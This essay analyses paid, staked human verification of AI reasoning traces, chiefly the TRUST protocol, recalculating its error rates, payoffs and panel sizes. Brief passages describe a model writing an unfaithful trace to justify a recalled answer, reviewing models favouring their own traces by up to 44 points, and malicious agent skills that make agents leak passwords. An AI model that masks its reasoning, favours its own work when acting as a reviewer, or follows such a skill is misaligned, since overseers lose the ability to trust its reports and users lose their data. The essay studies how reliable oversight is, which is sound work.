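# Paid human verification of AI reasoning: incentives, error rates and whether a crowd can certify a reasoning trace

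## What paid reviewers check and what it means to certify a reasoning trace

Paid human verification of AI reasoning means paying people to judge whether an AI system's finished answer or its reasoning trace is correct. A reasoning trace is the written steps the system produces on the way to an answer. AI companies already buy such judgements in large numbers. Under some newer designs, reviewers would also put down a deposit, vote on each piece of a trace, and lose part of the deposit when their vote is counted as wrong. It is an open question how much such a crowd's approval is worth, and in particular whether it can certify that every step of a trace is correct.

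### One right answer, two traces

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for one such design, uses a medical example to explain why anyone would check the steps. The task is to calculate a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, a points system for stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). The patient is a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and no other risk factors. High blood pressure and diabetes each add one point, so the correct score is 2.

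The first trace applies all eight scoring rules and takes the evidence for each from the patient's notes. The second trace also reaches a score of 2, but by stranger reasoning. For the rule about patients of 75 and over, it compares 75 with the man's weight (85 kg), then switches to his creatinine level, a blood measure of kidney function, and awards no points because 1.4 is less than 75. It skips the rule for ages 65 to 74. It awards the point for high blood pressure because raised creatinine suggests kidney disease, which often goes with high blood pressure, although the notes state the diagnosis. It then handles vascular disease and sex in one step. Anyone who checks only the final score will pass both traces, but the second procedure would give an 80-year-old with the same creatinine level no points for age, where the rules give two.

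Huang and colleagues count four critical errors in the second trace, but that count is debatable. Combining two rules that each correctly add zero asserts nothing false, and the skipped rule would have added nothing for a man of 58. A *step* is one unit of a trace that a reviewer can judge sound or unsound, which requires a definition of unsound. For physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as an error if it commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, and neither is making a plausible claim without proving it. By those rules, the second trace has one clear error, the age comparison, and three arguable ones.

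A right answer therefore doesn't guarantee *trace-level correctness*, which requires every step the conclusion depends on to be sound. How often right answers come with faulty traces depends heavily on which errors are counted. Yeadon and colleagues took 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 hard physics questions and looked for the first false step in each, combining annotations by physicists with a debate between AI models. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. Eight of those errors were in a branch that the model explored or later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the conclusion. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two cases. The share of right answers with a faulty trace is therefore about 16% if every false step counts, and about 1% if only substantive failures in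 the supporting argument do.

The gap looks wider in medical calculation. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) regraded GPT-4o on a set of clinical calculators, marking the formula, the values taken from the notes and the arithmetic separately. Its accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, though some of that fall came from replacing a 5% tolerance on the final number with a much tighter one. For competition mathematics, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of models flagged 0.17 fatal defects per right-answer trace from one model, against 2.31 per wrong-answer trace. Some of those flags may be false alarms.

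*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose the model had recalled a score of 2 from a similar patient and then written the first trace to justify it. The answer would be right and every step sound, but a reviewer who had only the text could not tell that the trace was unfaithful. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) calls a visible trace "suggestive evidence, not proof of mechanism". An earlier version of the stroke-score paper, *TRUST* (2025), nonetheless lists faithfulness among the things its reviewers would audit, along with harmlessness and logical consistency. Reviewers can judge a trace's logic by reading it, but they would need evidence about the model to judge its faithfulness.

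### Who checks today, and what a stake adds

Much of today's paid checking runs through staffing platforms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, whose contractors write prompts, evaluate machine reasoning and grade outputs for AI companies. Mercor alone hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The median rate advertised on one job board was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, according to the live count in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). For law, medicine and finance, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 on one platform and $24 on another. Mercor puts its own average at $111 an hour and the trade's at $31, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på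 att träna AI*. Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some of them using AI to critique the AI. One contractor told Bianet that a client had cut the time allowed per task and that overruns went unpaid. The Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) follows a woman whose project stopped two days after she started and never resumed. Dagens PS also reports a worker's complaint of losing an account and $3,000 in unpaid work over accusations of cheating, which the worker rejects.

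In these accounts, the platform or its client decides whether the work was good enough, and the reviewer risks losing wages. Staked designs replace that discretion with a rule. A *stake* is a deposit that the reviewer posts before starting. Eigen Labs, which developed the staking platform EigenLayer, compares it in a white paper to the medallion that taxi drivers need in some cities. *Slashing* is the loss of some or all of the stake as a penalty. For example, a reviewer who stakes $100 and approves the creatinine step might get $92 back.

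Slashing requires a verdict to compare with the reviewer's. That verdict can come from a *gold question*, also called a honeypot, an item with a known answer mixed into the ordinary work. For example, an operator could put the flawed stroke trace in the queue and see who approves it. The verdict can also come from *consensus*, the result of the reviewers' own vote. If four out of five reviewers pass the creatinine step, "pass" becomes the official answer and the fifth reviewer is counted as wrong. Huang and colleagues define an incorrect vote this way, as one that disagrees with consensus.

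### Re-running a computation and judging an argument

Slashing works best when cheating can be proved. Suppose a customer pays a stranger to run a particular AI model and suspects that the stranger ran a cheaper one. Rerunning the right model on the same input settles the matter if two honest runs give identical results. On ordinary graphics processors, their results may differ because the hardware adds numbers in varying order, and in floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

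*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removed that obstacle by fixing the order of operations in software. When two providers then report different results, a referee compares fingerprints of their intermediate states to find the first stage at which they diverge, then the first single operation, and computes that operation itself. This identifies at least one provider whose result is wrong. The customer gets the correct result if even one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) also relies on re-running the computation, and adds a financial penalty. An operator posts a stake and publishes its output, which anyone may challenge within a set period. If someone does, a committee re-runs the request and votes on whether the result matches byte for byte. The operator loses its stake if it doesn't match.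 The design assumes that honest parties hold two thirds of the staked money, but the committee's verdict can be checked by another re-run.

None of this tests whether the output is good. If someone re-runs the model that wrote the flawed stroke trace and everything works as intended, the model produces the same flawed trace and the operator keeps its stake.

Gaia, a network of independently run AI servers, is a halfway case. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) describes how its validators put the same questions to all the servers that are supposed to run a given model and flag those whose answers lie far from the rest, without re-running anything. In tests, the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within any one model's, so a server running a different model from the rest stands out. But if most servers ran the wrong model, the validators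 would flag those running the right one.

There is no test like *Verde*'s for whether an argument is sound, though parts of an argument may be testable. A machine can redo the arithmetic, and developers can run code to see whether it works, but 科技迷M points out that a financial analysis has no objective test of whether it is good. Even formal proof requires some judgement. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), models must repair software and prove the repair correct, and three judges vote on whether the formal specification is the right one. In one case, all three ran the proof checker and accepted the specification as sound and complete, but then rejected it as unfaithful to the program. One judge explained that the specification did not distinguish between two kinds of error and omitted the text that the program returns.

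Eigen Labs makes the same distinction for digital work in general. Some faults can be proved by mathematics alone, while others depend on agreement among observers. The white paper's example of the second kind is a price feed that reports one bitcoin as worth one dollar, which any two reasonable people would recognise as a fault. A bad inference on the ninth line of a derivation belongs in the same class only if competent readers agree about it. Where they disagree, penalising whoever departs from the majority can punish an honest minority, which is why Eigen Labs rejects that rule.

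The penalty for misjudging an argument must then be based on gold questions, later outcomes or other people's votes, all of which are weaker than a re-run. Gold questions depend on a correct answer key, but of 99 published physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer they judged incorrect or physically defective. A reviewer who got one of those questions right would lose money. Later outcomes mostly test the answer, so they can miss flawed reasoning that reaches the right one, as in the stroke trace. Votes measure whether people agree, and people can agree on a flawed argument.

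### What a certificate would need

Reviewers can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* means approving something wrong, such as the step that checks the patient's creatinine instead of his age. *False rejection* means rejecting something right, such as the diabetes step when the notes record diabetes. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports a false acceptance rate of 9.7% and a false rejection rate of 11.4% for an automated verifier of grade-school mathematics. The share of approved traces that contain an error also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all checked traces that are sound. If nine traces in ten are sound, about 1 in 80 of the traces this verifier approves contains an error. If only two in ten are sound, about 3 in 10 of the approved traces do.

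Certifying a trace means approving it with a stated and justified bound on the chance that it contains an error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what this requires when the checker is a fallible person. They call a review (δ, γ)-certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. The second condition is needed because a reviewer who rejected every claim would meet the first but be useless.

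Their example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and breaks at least one, an organiser who checks a requirement at random will find a broken one with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is. With 20 requirements, a single check may let a bad schedule through 95% of the time, so the number of passed checks has to reach a threshold before the organiser accepts the schedule. Each extra check also gives the organiser another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. Anyone applying the theorems has to supply two numbers for their own case: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

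The chance that a random check will catch an error is easier to calculate for a schedule than for a reasoning trace. In both cases, the check has a known probability of landing on the error, but the organiser of a schedule then only has to compare two entries, while the reader of a trace has to see what is wrong with an inference. Error rates can instead be estimated from labelled examples. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) does this to certify the opening steps of a trace, assuming that future traces resemble the labelled ones used for calibration. The resulting bound is an average over similar traces, is affected by the annotators' mistakes, and may no longer hold when a new model writes the traces.

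A certificate from a paid crowd would have to cover the vote on the whole trace, since a low error rate on single steps does not ensure a low error rate on a chain of them. It would guarantee that, under certain assumptions, the crowd approves a trace with an unsound step in its main argument with probability at most δ. Six of these assumptions matter most, and evidence could test each of them.

- Can the reviewers tell a sound step from an unsound one? Huang and colleagues themselves put the error rate of human experts at about 30%.
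- Do reviewers make the effort, when approving everything unread (rubber-stamping) takes less time?
- Are their mistakes independent? With AI judges, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that adding more of them can make a wrong answer likelier to pass if they share blind spots.
- Are most of the votes honest or, where votes count by stake, is most of the money in honest hands?
- Can a reviewer judge one piece of the trace without the rest? The flawed stroke trace leaves out the rule for ages 65 to 74, and a reviewer who sees one step at a time has no step to mark wrong.
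- Does the trace reflect the reasoning that produced the answer? If it does not, even a perfect verdict on the text says little about how the model will handle the next patient.

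## A full design with stakes and penalties: the TRUST protocol

Most of these assumptions appear as explicit numbers in TRUST, the protocol behind the stroke-score example. Huang and colleagues described it in October 2025 and extended it in April 2026. It covers every step from a raw trace to a reward or penalty for each reviewer, and it includes a theorem about safety and profit.

### Dividing the trace and routing the pieces

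A language model first divides the trace into a graph with five levels: goal, strategy, tactic, step and operation. In an example from the 2025 version of *TRUST*, a baker called Marie wants to know how many days of profit will pay for a $1,040 cash register. The goal is that question. The strategy is to work out her daily revenue ($152) and profit ($130), the tactic is to divide the price by the profit, the step is to double-check the calculation, and the operations are individual calculations such as 40 × 2 = 80. Links between the pieces record relations such as "depends on" and "contradicts". If one piece fails, the protocol also fails everything that depends on it, without a separate vote. Huang and colleagues call each piece that reviewers vote on a *segment*, since "step" is the name of one level.

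The division can itself introduce errors. In the appendix to *TRUST* (2025), a trace for a problem about a tunnel gives the correct answer of 180 days for the builders' original schedule. The sample graph for the same problem uses a different term in the calculation and ends with about 365 days, which doesn't follow even from the graph's own figures. If the model built that graph from that trace, reviewers would be voting on reasoning that the first model never produced. The protocol's error analysis doesn't allow for such errors.

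Each segment then goes to one of three kinds of reviewer. Programs check operations. Language models take the easy and medium steps and people take the hard ones, while tactics, strategies and goals may go to either. In Marie's case, programs get seven of the 14 segments, models five and people two. The two for people are the restated question and the final double-check, both of which the graph marks as low in complexity. In the 2026 version, Huang and colleagues work with these values:

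| | Programs | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0 | about 0.05 | about 0.30 |
| Hostile share | 0 | 0 | up to 0.10 |
| Cost per check | $0.001–0.01 | $0.01–0.10 | $1–10 |
| Time per check | under 0.1 seconds | 1–5 seconds | minutes to hours |
| Share of segments | 60–70% | 25–35% | 5–10% |

Programs have a zero error rate by construction, but only on what a program can check. In another example from the 2025 *TRUST*, Alec is running for class president and wants to know how many more votes he needs. Two models answer 5 and 10, depending on whether they count five classmates who are only "thinking about" voting for him. The arithmetic in both traces is right, so a program would pass every operation.

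Huang and colleagues describe the error rates of 5% for models and 30% for humans as empirical but cite no measurement for either, and the hostile shares are assumptions. The 5% is hard to reconcile with their own 2025 test, in which the best single model judged 67.7% of items correctly, although the models were small and the subjects advanced. They also say human reviewers are generally more reliable than models, yet give them six times the error rate. Both can be true if the rates refer to different work, since people get the harder segments. The prices are also estimates. At those prices, having five people check each human segment of a 100-segment trace would cost between $25 and $500.

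### Choosing reviewers and counting votes

Reviewers register by posting a stake, and human experts must also prove their credentials. For each segment, the protocol randomly picks reviewers of the right type, with probability proportional to their stake. Each reviewer receives the encryption keys for that segment and for the segments directly above it in the graph. This is meant to stop anyone from reconstructing the whole trace and using it to copy the company's model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, reviewers may miss an error that spans several segments if each segment looks valid on its own.

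Votes are secret until a deadline. Each reviewer combines "pass" or "fail" with a random number, runs the result through a hash function (which turns any text into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse), and publishes the fingerprint. Without the random number, anyone could fingerprint both possible votes and see which one matched. After the deadline, reviewers publish their votes and random numbers, and a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, checks them against the fingerprints. A reviewer who doesn't reveal a vote forfeits the stake for that round.

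This stops reviewers from copying votes off the public record, but they can still message each other, and their errors may still be correlated. Huang and colleagues suggest drawing AI reviewers from different model families to reduce this correlation, but they assume in their calculations that all errors are independent.

A segment passes if "pass" votes carry at least 66% of the stake on the panel. Stake thus affects both who is drawn for the panel and how much each vote counts. If one of five reviewers holds 70% of the panel's stake, that reviewer decides alone. Huang and colleagues mention a cap on individual stakes but give no figure. When they calculate how often a segment passes, they ignore stake and weight every vote equally, so a panel of five needs four correct votes. For human panels with 30% error and 10% hostility, they report a pass rate of 84.7%, far higher than their own formula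 gives.

The final count covers the whole trace. The protocol adds up the weights of the segments that passed, and the trace passes if this total reaches a set fraction, β, of the maximum. In symbols, with B = 1 for a segment that passed and 0 for one that failed, the rule is:

Σ wB ≥ β Σ w

Huang and colleagues recommend a β between 0.55 and 0.75, so a trace can pass even when reviewers fail several of its segments. The flawed stroke trace has seven written parts: six rule checks and the final score. If each part is a segment of equal weight and reviewers fail only the age comparison, 86% of the segments pass and so does the trace. If they also fail the inference about high blood pressure and the combined rule, 57% pass, which is still enough at β = 0.55.

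The 2026 version also has a stricter rule, under which every segment on the path from the goal to the answer must pass and no contradiction may remain. This is much closer to trace-level correctness, but Huang and colleagues don't explain how it fits with the weighted total, and their theorem covers only the total.

When a trace fails, the protocol deletes the faulty segments and everything that depends on them, asks the model to rewrite that part using the reviewers' criticism, and audits the result again, for up to five rounds by default. This is a sensible way to repair a trace, but it complicates certification because each new audit is another chance to pass a faulty segment by mistake. If panels wrongly passed a faulty segment one time in ten, independently in each round, a model that kept writing faulty versions would get one through within five rounds about 41% of the time.

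### Rewards, reputation and slashing

The payoff rule applies to human reviewers. A reviewer whose vote agrees with consensus earns R. A reviewer who disagrees either loses P or, if the penalty isn't triggered, gets nothing. The chance of a penalty depends on reputation, r, a score between 0 and 1:

s(r) = pₘᵢₙ + (pₘₐₓ − pₘᵢₙ)(1 − r)

After each vote, the protocol multiplies the reviewer's reputation by 0.9, then adds 0.1 if the reviewer agreed with the consensus. A reviewer at 0.80 would rise to 0.82 or drop to 0.72. In the main example, R = 6, P = 8, pₘᵢₙ = 0.2 and pₘₐₓ = 0.5, so the chance of slashing ranges from 20% for a perfect reputation to 50% for the worst.

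For an honest reviewer with error rate ε, Huang and colleagues give the average payoff per segment as:

(1 − ε)R − εP·s(r)

A reviewer with a 30% error rate and the worst reputation averages 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3.0. A hostile reviewer who always votes against consensus and has lost all reputation averages −0.5 × 8 = −4.0.

The formula treats the chance of being right as the chance of agreeing with consensus, but the two differ whenever the panel is wrong. Suppose a reviewer with a reputation of 0.9 sees that the creatinine comparison in the stroke trace is nonsense but expects the others to pass it. The reviewer earns 6 by voting with them and loses 1.84 on average by voting honestly.

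The rule also lets reviewers profit without doing any work. Even a reviewer with the worst reputation makes money if they agree with consensus more than 40% of the time. Someone who flips a coin agrees half the time and earns at least 1.0 per segment on average. Random guessers lose money in the 2025 *TRUST* simulation, but these payoffs can't produce that result if a guess has an even chance of matching the verdict.

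Huang and colleagues discuss rubber-stamping, and estimate that 70–85% of segments are sound. Their remedy is gold questions, which would contain obvious contradictions, subtle slips such as a wrong sign, or specialist errors such as a misapplied statute. They would also look for reviewers whose approval rate stays high as the segments get harder. But the payoff formula includes neither check, and on its own would let a rubber-stamper profit.

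### The Safety-Profitability Theorem

The theorem is meant to show that one set of parameters can make the audit reliable and honest work profitable at the same time. In addition to the symbols above, let λ be the number of segments per hour, T the number of hours, and ε* the highest acceptable chance of a failure in that time. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of a trace's weighted total, and c the share of P that a hostile reviewer should lose per segment. Huang and colleagues set three conditions:

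1. The expected total must clear the threshold by a wide enough margin: μ − βΣw ≥ √(½σ² ln(λT/ε*)).
2. The reward must outweigh the expected penalties for honest mistakes: R > ε/(1 − ε) × P·pₘₐₓ.
3. Slashing must be frequent enough even for reviewers with a good reputation: pₘᵢₙ ≥ c/(1 − α), where α = P·pₘₐₓ/(R + P·pₘₐₓ).

Three conclusions follow. First, the chance that any trace fails the audit in the period is at most ε*. Second, an honest reviewer is very unlikely to end the period without a profit. If m is the lowest average payoff from honest work and v is a bound on the variance of the payoff, then:

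Pr(honest total ≤ 0) ≤ exp[−λTm² / (2v + ⅔Rm)]

Third, a hostile reviewer loses at least λTcP on average. The bound on the reviewer's chance of breaking even has the same form as before, with cP in place of m.

The example's values easily satisfy the second condition, because 6 is greater than 1.71, but they violate the third. With α = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the minimum slashing probability must be at least 0.33, and the example uses 0.2. The 2025 *TRUST* applies the theorem to these values anyway. In the 2026 version, Huang and colleagues notice the violation and raise the minimum to 0.35, though an earlier section of the white paper still uses 0.2.

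The TRUST white paper then calculates that over 24 hours an honest reviewer has a chance below 10⁻⁸⁸ of failing to profit, and a hostile one a chance below 10⁻²⁷ of breaking even. This assumes 60 segments an hour, so a human reviewer would have to judge one segment a minute for 24 hours without a break. By the paper's own estimate, a human check takes minutes to hours. A longer period would solve that problem, but the probabilities would still depend on independent errors and on a consensus that matches the truth.

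The proof of the first conclusion also contains a slip. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded terms is likely to fall below its mean. The inequality uses the sum of the squared weights, but the theorem uses the variance σ², which is at most a quarter as large. Replacing σ² with that sum fixes the proof but makes the margin required by the first condition at least twice as wide.

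A bigger problem for certification is that the first conclusion covers only valid traces. The calculation counts a segment as passed when enough reviewers vote *correctly*. A correct vote is "pass" for a sound segment but "fail" for an unsound one, so the formula doesn't describe approval of unsound segments. Huang and colleagues themselves summarise the result as a bound on a valid trace failing the audit. The theorem therefore limits false rejection but not false acceptance, which a certificate has to bound.

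The 2025 *TRUST* paper plots false positives for different values of β and shows a range in which accuracy exceeds 99.99%. That accuracy comes from assumed error rates rather than observed audits. With any β in the recommended range, a long trace would still pass if one segment of ordinary weight failed and the rest passed.

### What the tests measured

For its main accuracy test, the 2025 paper *TRUST* used 200 traces from a dataset with annotations for each reasoning step and final answer, in subjects such as engineering, physics and biology. TRUST judged 72.4% correctly, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of language models and 67.7% for the best single model. When Huang and colleagues flipped a fifth of the segment votes to imitate corrupt reviewers, TRUST fell to 63.4% and the majority vote to 61.4%.

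TRUST's lead over majority voting shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.0 as corruption rises, although the paper concludes that TRUST degrades more gracefully and that its advantage widens. At the highest corruption level, TRUST is still ahead, but by less than the 3.8-point spread reported for its score. Flipping votes is also a mild attack, since real colluders could concentrate on the one trace they wanted to get through.

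An accuracy of 72.4% is modest, and the figure doesn't separate flawed traces that passed from sound ones that failed. If the test had the 70–85% share of sound segments that Huang and colleagues consider typical, a reviewer who approved every segment would be right at least 70% of the time. In the 2026 version, they present the same 72.4% as the reliability of open-source models after filtering, up from 45%, although in the original experiment it was the accuracy of the audit.

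A second test measured whether models favour their own traces when reviewing. According to the main text of the 2025 paper *TRUST*, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and GPT-OSS-20B wrote traces for 200 questions in four domains (the appendix describes 300 questions in six). Bias was a model's approval rate for its own traces minus its approval rate for the other model's. GPT-OSS-20B approved its own traces more often by 44.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek-R1-1.5B approved its own less often by 11.3 points. TRUST hides the author of each segment, which removes the most direct way for a model to favour its own work, though it might still recognise its own style.

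TRUST was 34.1% accurate in this test. It beat every voting ensemble but did worse than two single models, Qwen-7B at 38.4% and GPT-OSS-20B, which reached 60.9% despite its bias. If the task was a simple choice between pass and fail, 34.1% is worse than flipping a coin. Huang and colleagues still describe the result as higher accuracy without bias, but they give no bias score for TRUST.

People took part in only one of the tests. Huang and colleagues recruited 15 doctoral students in computer science to audit traces for ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Verdicts were graded by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive verdicts that were right with the share of actual positives that reviewers found. TRUST, which combined the students with models and programs, scored 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the students alone and between 0.30 and 0.50 for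 single models. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. TRUST scored 0.074 and the students alone scored 0.34.

The method of division seems to have mattered a great deal. When Huang and colleagues replaced the five-level graph with plain blocks of text, F1 fell to 0.40, whether the blocks had two sentences, five to seven, or a random number between two and six. That is well below the score for people working without TRUST. However, all three variants used GPT-OSS-20B, and it isn't clear that people reviewed the segments in the same way, so the division may not account for the whole drop.

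Ten problems can show that reviewers understand the form and that the parts of the system work together, but they can't establish a low error rate. Even if all ten had produced flawed traces, a panel that misses 26% of flawed traces would catch every one about one time in twenty. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a panel would have to catch about 300 flawed traces in a row. Having 15 students review the same ten problems doesn't solve this, because there are still only ten problems. The 2026 *TRUST* reports 30 participants instead of 15, with the same F1 and Brier scores and no explanation.

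The students also had an easier task than the protocol's reviewers would. The form in the 2025 *TRUST* showed them the full original question, the earlier steps, the step under review and what followed from it, whereas the protocol is supposed to keep the full prompt from any single reviewer. The description of the study mentions no pay, deposit or penalty, so it is not evidence of how people behave with their own money at risk. The published curves of reviewers' reputations and profits come from simulation.

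### Letting later outcomes correct the vote

Another design keeps the immediate penalty but makes reputation depend on what happens afterwards. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses staked votes to vet *skills*, which are packages of instructions and tools that AI agents load. A malicious skill can make an agent hand over passwords or files, so reviewers judge whether the skill is safe.

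At least five reviewers stake money and vote. Votes are weighted by reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and not by stake, because otherwise a rich attacker could dominate. A skill needs 60% of the weighted vote to be approved. As soon as voting closes, reviewers on the winning side earn a reward in proportion to their reputation, and those on the losing side forfeit twice the base reward. If an approved skill then gets through a monitoring period without incident, everyone who voted "safe" gains 15 reputation points. If it later turns out to be malicious, they lose 30 points and part of their stake, while the reviewers who voted "unsafe" gain reputation and share 40% of the confiscated money.

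This lets an honest minority be vindicated later, which TRUST's payoff rule does not, but they may still lose more than they get back. Suppose five reviewers with equal reputations approve a malicious skill by three votes to two. Each dissenter immediately loses two base rewards. When the skill is exposed as malicious, the three approvers forfeit six base rewards in total, and the dissenters' 40% share comes to 1.2 each. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the shortfall and rely on the reputation bonus to make up for it.

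Shen and colleagues' penalties are much harsher than TRUST's. A reviewer with full reputation has to agree with consensus two thirds of the time to break even. A newcomer starts with 100 points, earns a tenth of the reward and faces the full penalty, so the break-even rate is about 95%. The human expert in TRUST, who is right 70% of the time, would barely profit with full reputation and would probably never reach it. Shen and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by simulation. When the penalty was 1.5 times the base reward, reviewers who were right only 65% of the time still made money, and when it was four times the base reward, even reviewers who were right 80% of the time lost money.

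Shen and colleagues ran their main simulation for 600 rounds, starting each reviewer with 100 credits. Fully honest reviewers finished with 189 credits and those who were right 80% of the time with 148, while those who were right 30% of the time lost everything. But the simulation paid all reviewers at the full-reputation rate from the start, so it leaves out the rule's harshest effects on newcomers. They also prove that honest voting is the only equilibrium of a single round, assuming that all the other reviewers vote truthfully and the verdict is therefore right. The proof doesn't cover the case in which an honest reviewer faces a mistaken majority.

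No staked human panel has tested these incentives either. Shen and colleagues tested a committee of six automated scanning methods, each with one vote, on 1,079 real skills. They report that it was 97.6% accurate and approved 1.5% of the malicious skills.

Later outcomes help correct reviews of skills because a malicious skill may do something observable, such as sending data to a stranger. They mainly correct wrong approvals, since a skill that reviewers wrongly reject never runs. Outcomes are less helpful for reasoning traces because they rarely expose bad reasoning behind a right answer. Under this rule, the reviewers who passed the flawed stroke trace would gain 15 points each when the monitoring period ended.

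## From one reviewer's error rate to a verdict on a whole trace

Later outcomes seldom reveal bad reasoning behind a right answer, so certification of a trace has to depend mainly on the reviewers' votes. A group can be more accurate than any of its members, but the gain depends less on the group's size than on whether its members make the same mistakes.

### Majority votes of independent reviewers

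The basic result is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to any question with one right and one wrong answer, such as whether a step is sound. Suppose n reviewers vote independently, n is odd, and each reviewer is right with the same probability p. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of n. Summing this over every k above n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right. For three reviewers with p = 0.7, that chance is 0.343 (all three right) plus 0.441 (two right), or 78.4%.

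Two extra reviewers can change the verdict only if the vote was as close as possible. Write n as 2m − 1. A majority that was wrong by one vote becomes right if both newcomers are right, and a majority that was right by one vote becomes wrong if both are wrong. The net change in the majority's accuracy is:

C(2m − 1, m) × pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above one half. Going from three reviewers to five at p = 0.7 raises the majority's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, to 83.7%. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches p as the group grows, so the majority's accuracy approaches 100%. If p is below one half, the expression is negative, so each added pair makes the majority less accurate, and a very large group is almost certain to be wrong.

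### TRUST's panel of five, recalculated

TRUST's example panel has five people, at least four of whom must be right. With 10% of reviewers hostile and always wrong, and 30% error among the rest, each vote is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The chances are:

- five right votes: 0.63⁵ = 0.099
- four right votes: 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 = 0.291
- three right votes: 10 × 0.63³ × 0.37² = 0.342

*TRUST* states that the chance of at least four correct votes out of five is 0.847, but it is about 0.39. The paper's own formula, which first splits panels by their number of hostile reviewers, also gives 0.39. About 59% of panels have no hostile reviewers, and these reach four correct votes 53% of the time. Another 33% have one hostile reviewer and reach four 24% of the time. The rest have two or more and can't reach four. Requiring only a simple majority would raise the chance of a correct verdict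 to 0.73, or to 0.837 if there were no hostile reviewers, so no reading of the example produces the published figure.

There is still a good reason to require four votes. An unsound step then passes only if at least four reviewers get it wrong, which happens less often than three getting it wrong:

| "Pass" votes needed | Sound step passes | Unsound step passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 73% | 27% |
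| 4 of 5 | 39% | 6.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 10% | 0.7% |

A certificate depends on the figures in the last column, but TRUST's theorem bounds only how often valid traces are rejected. When four votes are needed to accept a step, the panel is fairly good at rejecting unsound steps but also rejects most sound ones.

Hiring more reviewers would not fix this under TRUST's rule, which requires 66% of the vote, because on average only 63% of votes are right. As the panel grows, the share of right votes approaches 63%, and the chance of passing a sound step falls towards zero. With 131 reviewers of equal weight, that chance would be about 24%. Without hostile reviewers, 70% of votes would be right on average, but that is only just above the threshold, so passing 99.9% of sound steps would take about 1,250 reviewers. The threshold for large panels of such fallible reviewers has to be closer to one half.

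### From ten steps to one trace

Suppose a trace has ten steps, each with its own panel, and the panels' errors are independent. The chance that all ten verdicts are right is the chance that one is right, raised to the tenth power. Even at TRUST's published figure of 0.847 per step, the result is only 0.19. At the 0.73 of a simple majority it is 0.045, and at 0.39 it is about 1 in 12,000.

If every step must pass, each extra step adds another chance to reject a sound trace. A trace with one unsound step is approved only if the panel passes that step, so under the four-vote rule its chance of approval can't exceed 6.6%, however long the trace is. Approval is weaker evidence of soundness than this bound suggests, because nearly all sound traces are rejected too. A sound ten-step trace and one with an unsound tenth step have the same chance of passing the first nine steps. Their chances of approval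 differ only because the panel passes the tenth step 39% of the time if it is sound and 6.6% if it is unsound. If the two kinds of trace are equally common, about one approved trace in seven is flawed.

For all ten verdicts to be right 99% of the time, each must be right with probability 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999. The normal approximation gives the panel size this requires under simple majority voting:

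n ≈ 3.09² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

Here 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that leaves one chance in a thousand in the tail. With p = 0.63, n is about 130. The hostile reviewers account for most of that number, since n would be about 50 if all reviewers were honest and right 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues also give a simpler but looser formula for panel size, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about 205 reviewers at an error rate of 37%.

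Checking ten steps with 130 reviewers each takes 1,300 checks. At TRUST's $1 to $10 per human check, one trace would cost $1,300 to $13,000. A later section of the white paper gives $0.50 to $2.00 per segment for human review, which would lower the cost to between $650 and $2,600. At the one to five minutes the paper's latency table lists for human verification, reviewers would spend 22 to 108 hours in total. The protocol sends people only the 5–10% of segments classed as too hard or ambiguous for a machine, so ten human-checked steps would belong to a trace of 100 to 200 segments. Each of those ten steps would still need 130 qualified reviewers.

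More accurate reviewers would cut the cost sharply. If errors are independent and a simple majority decides, 21 reviewers who are each right 80% of the time would reach the same 99.9% per step, as would seven who are each right 95% of the time. Improving individual reviewers, for example by giving them more time or showing them the whole trace, may therefore be cheaper than adding more of them.

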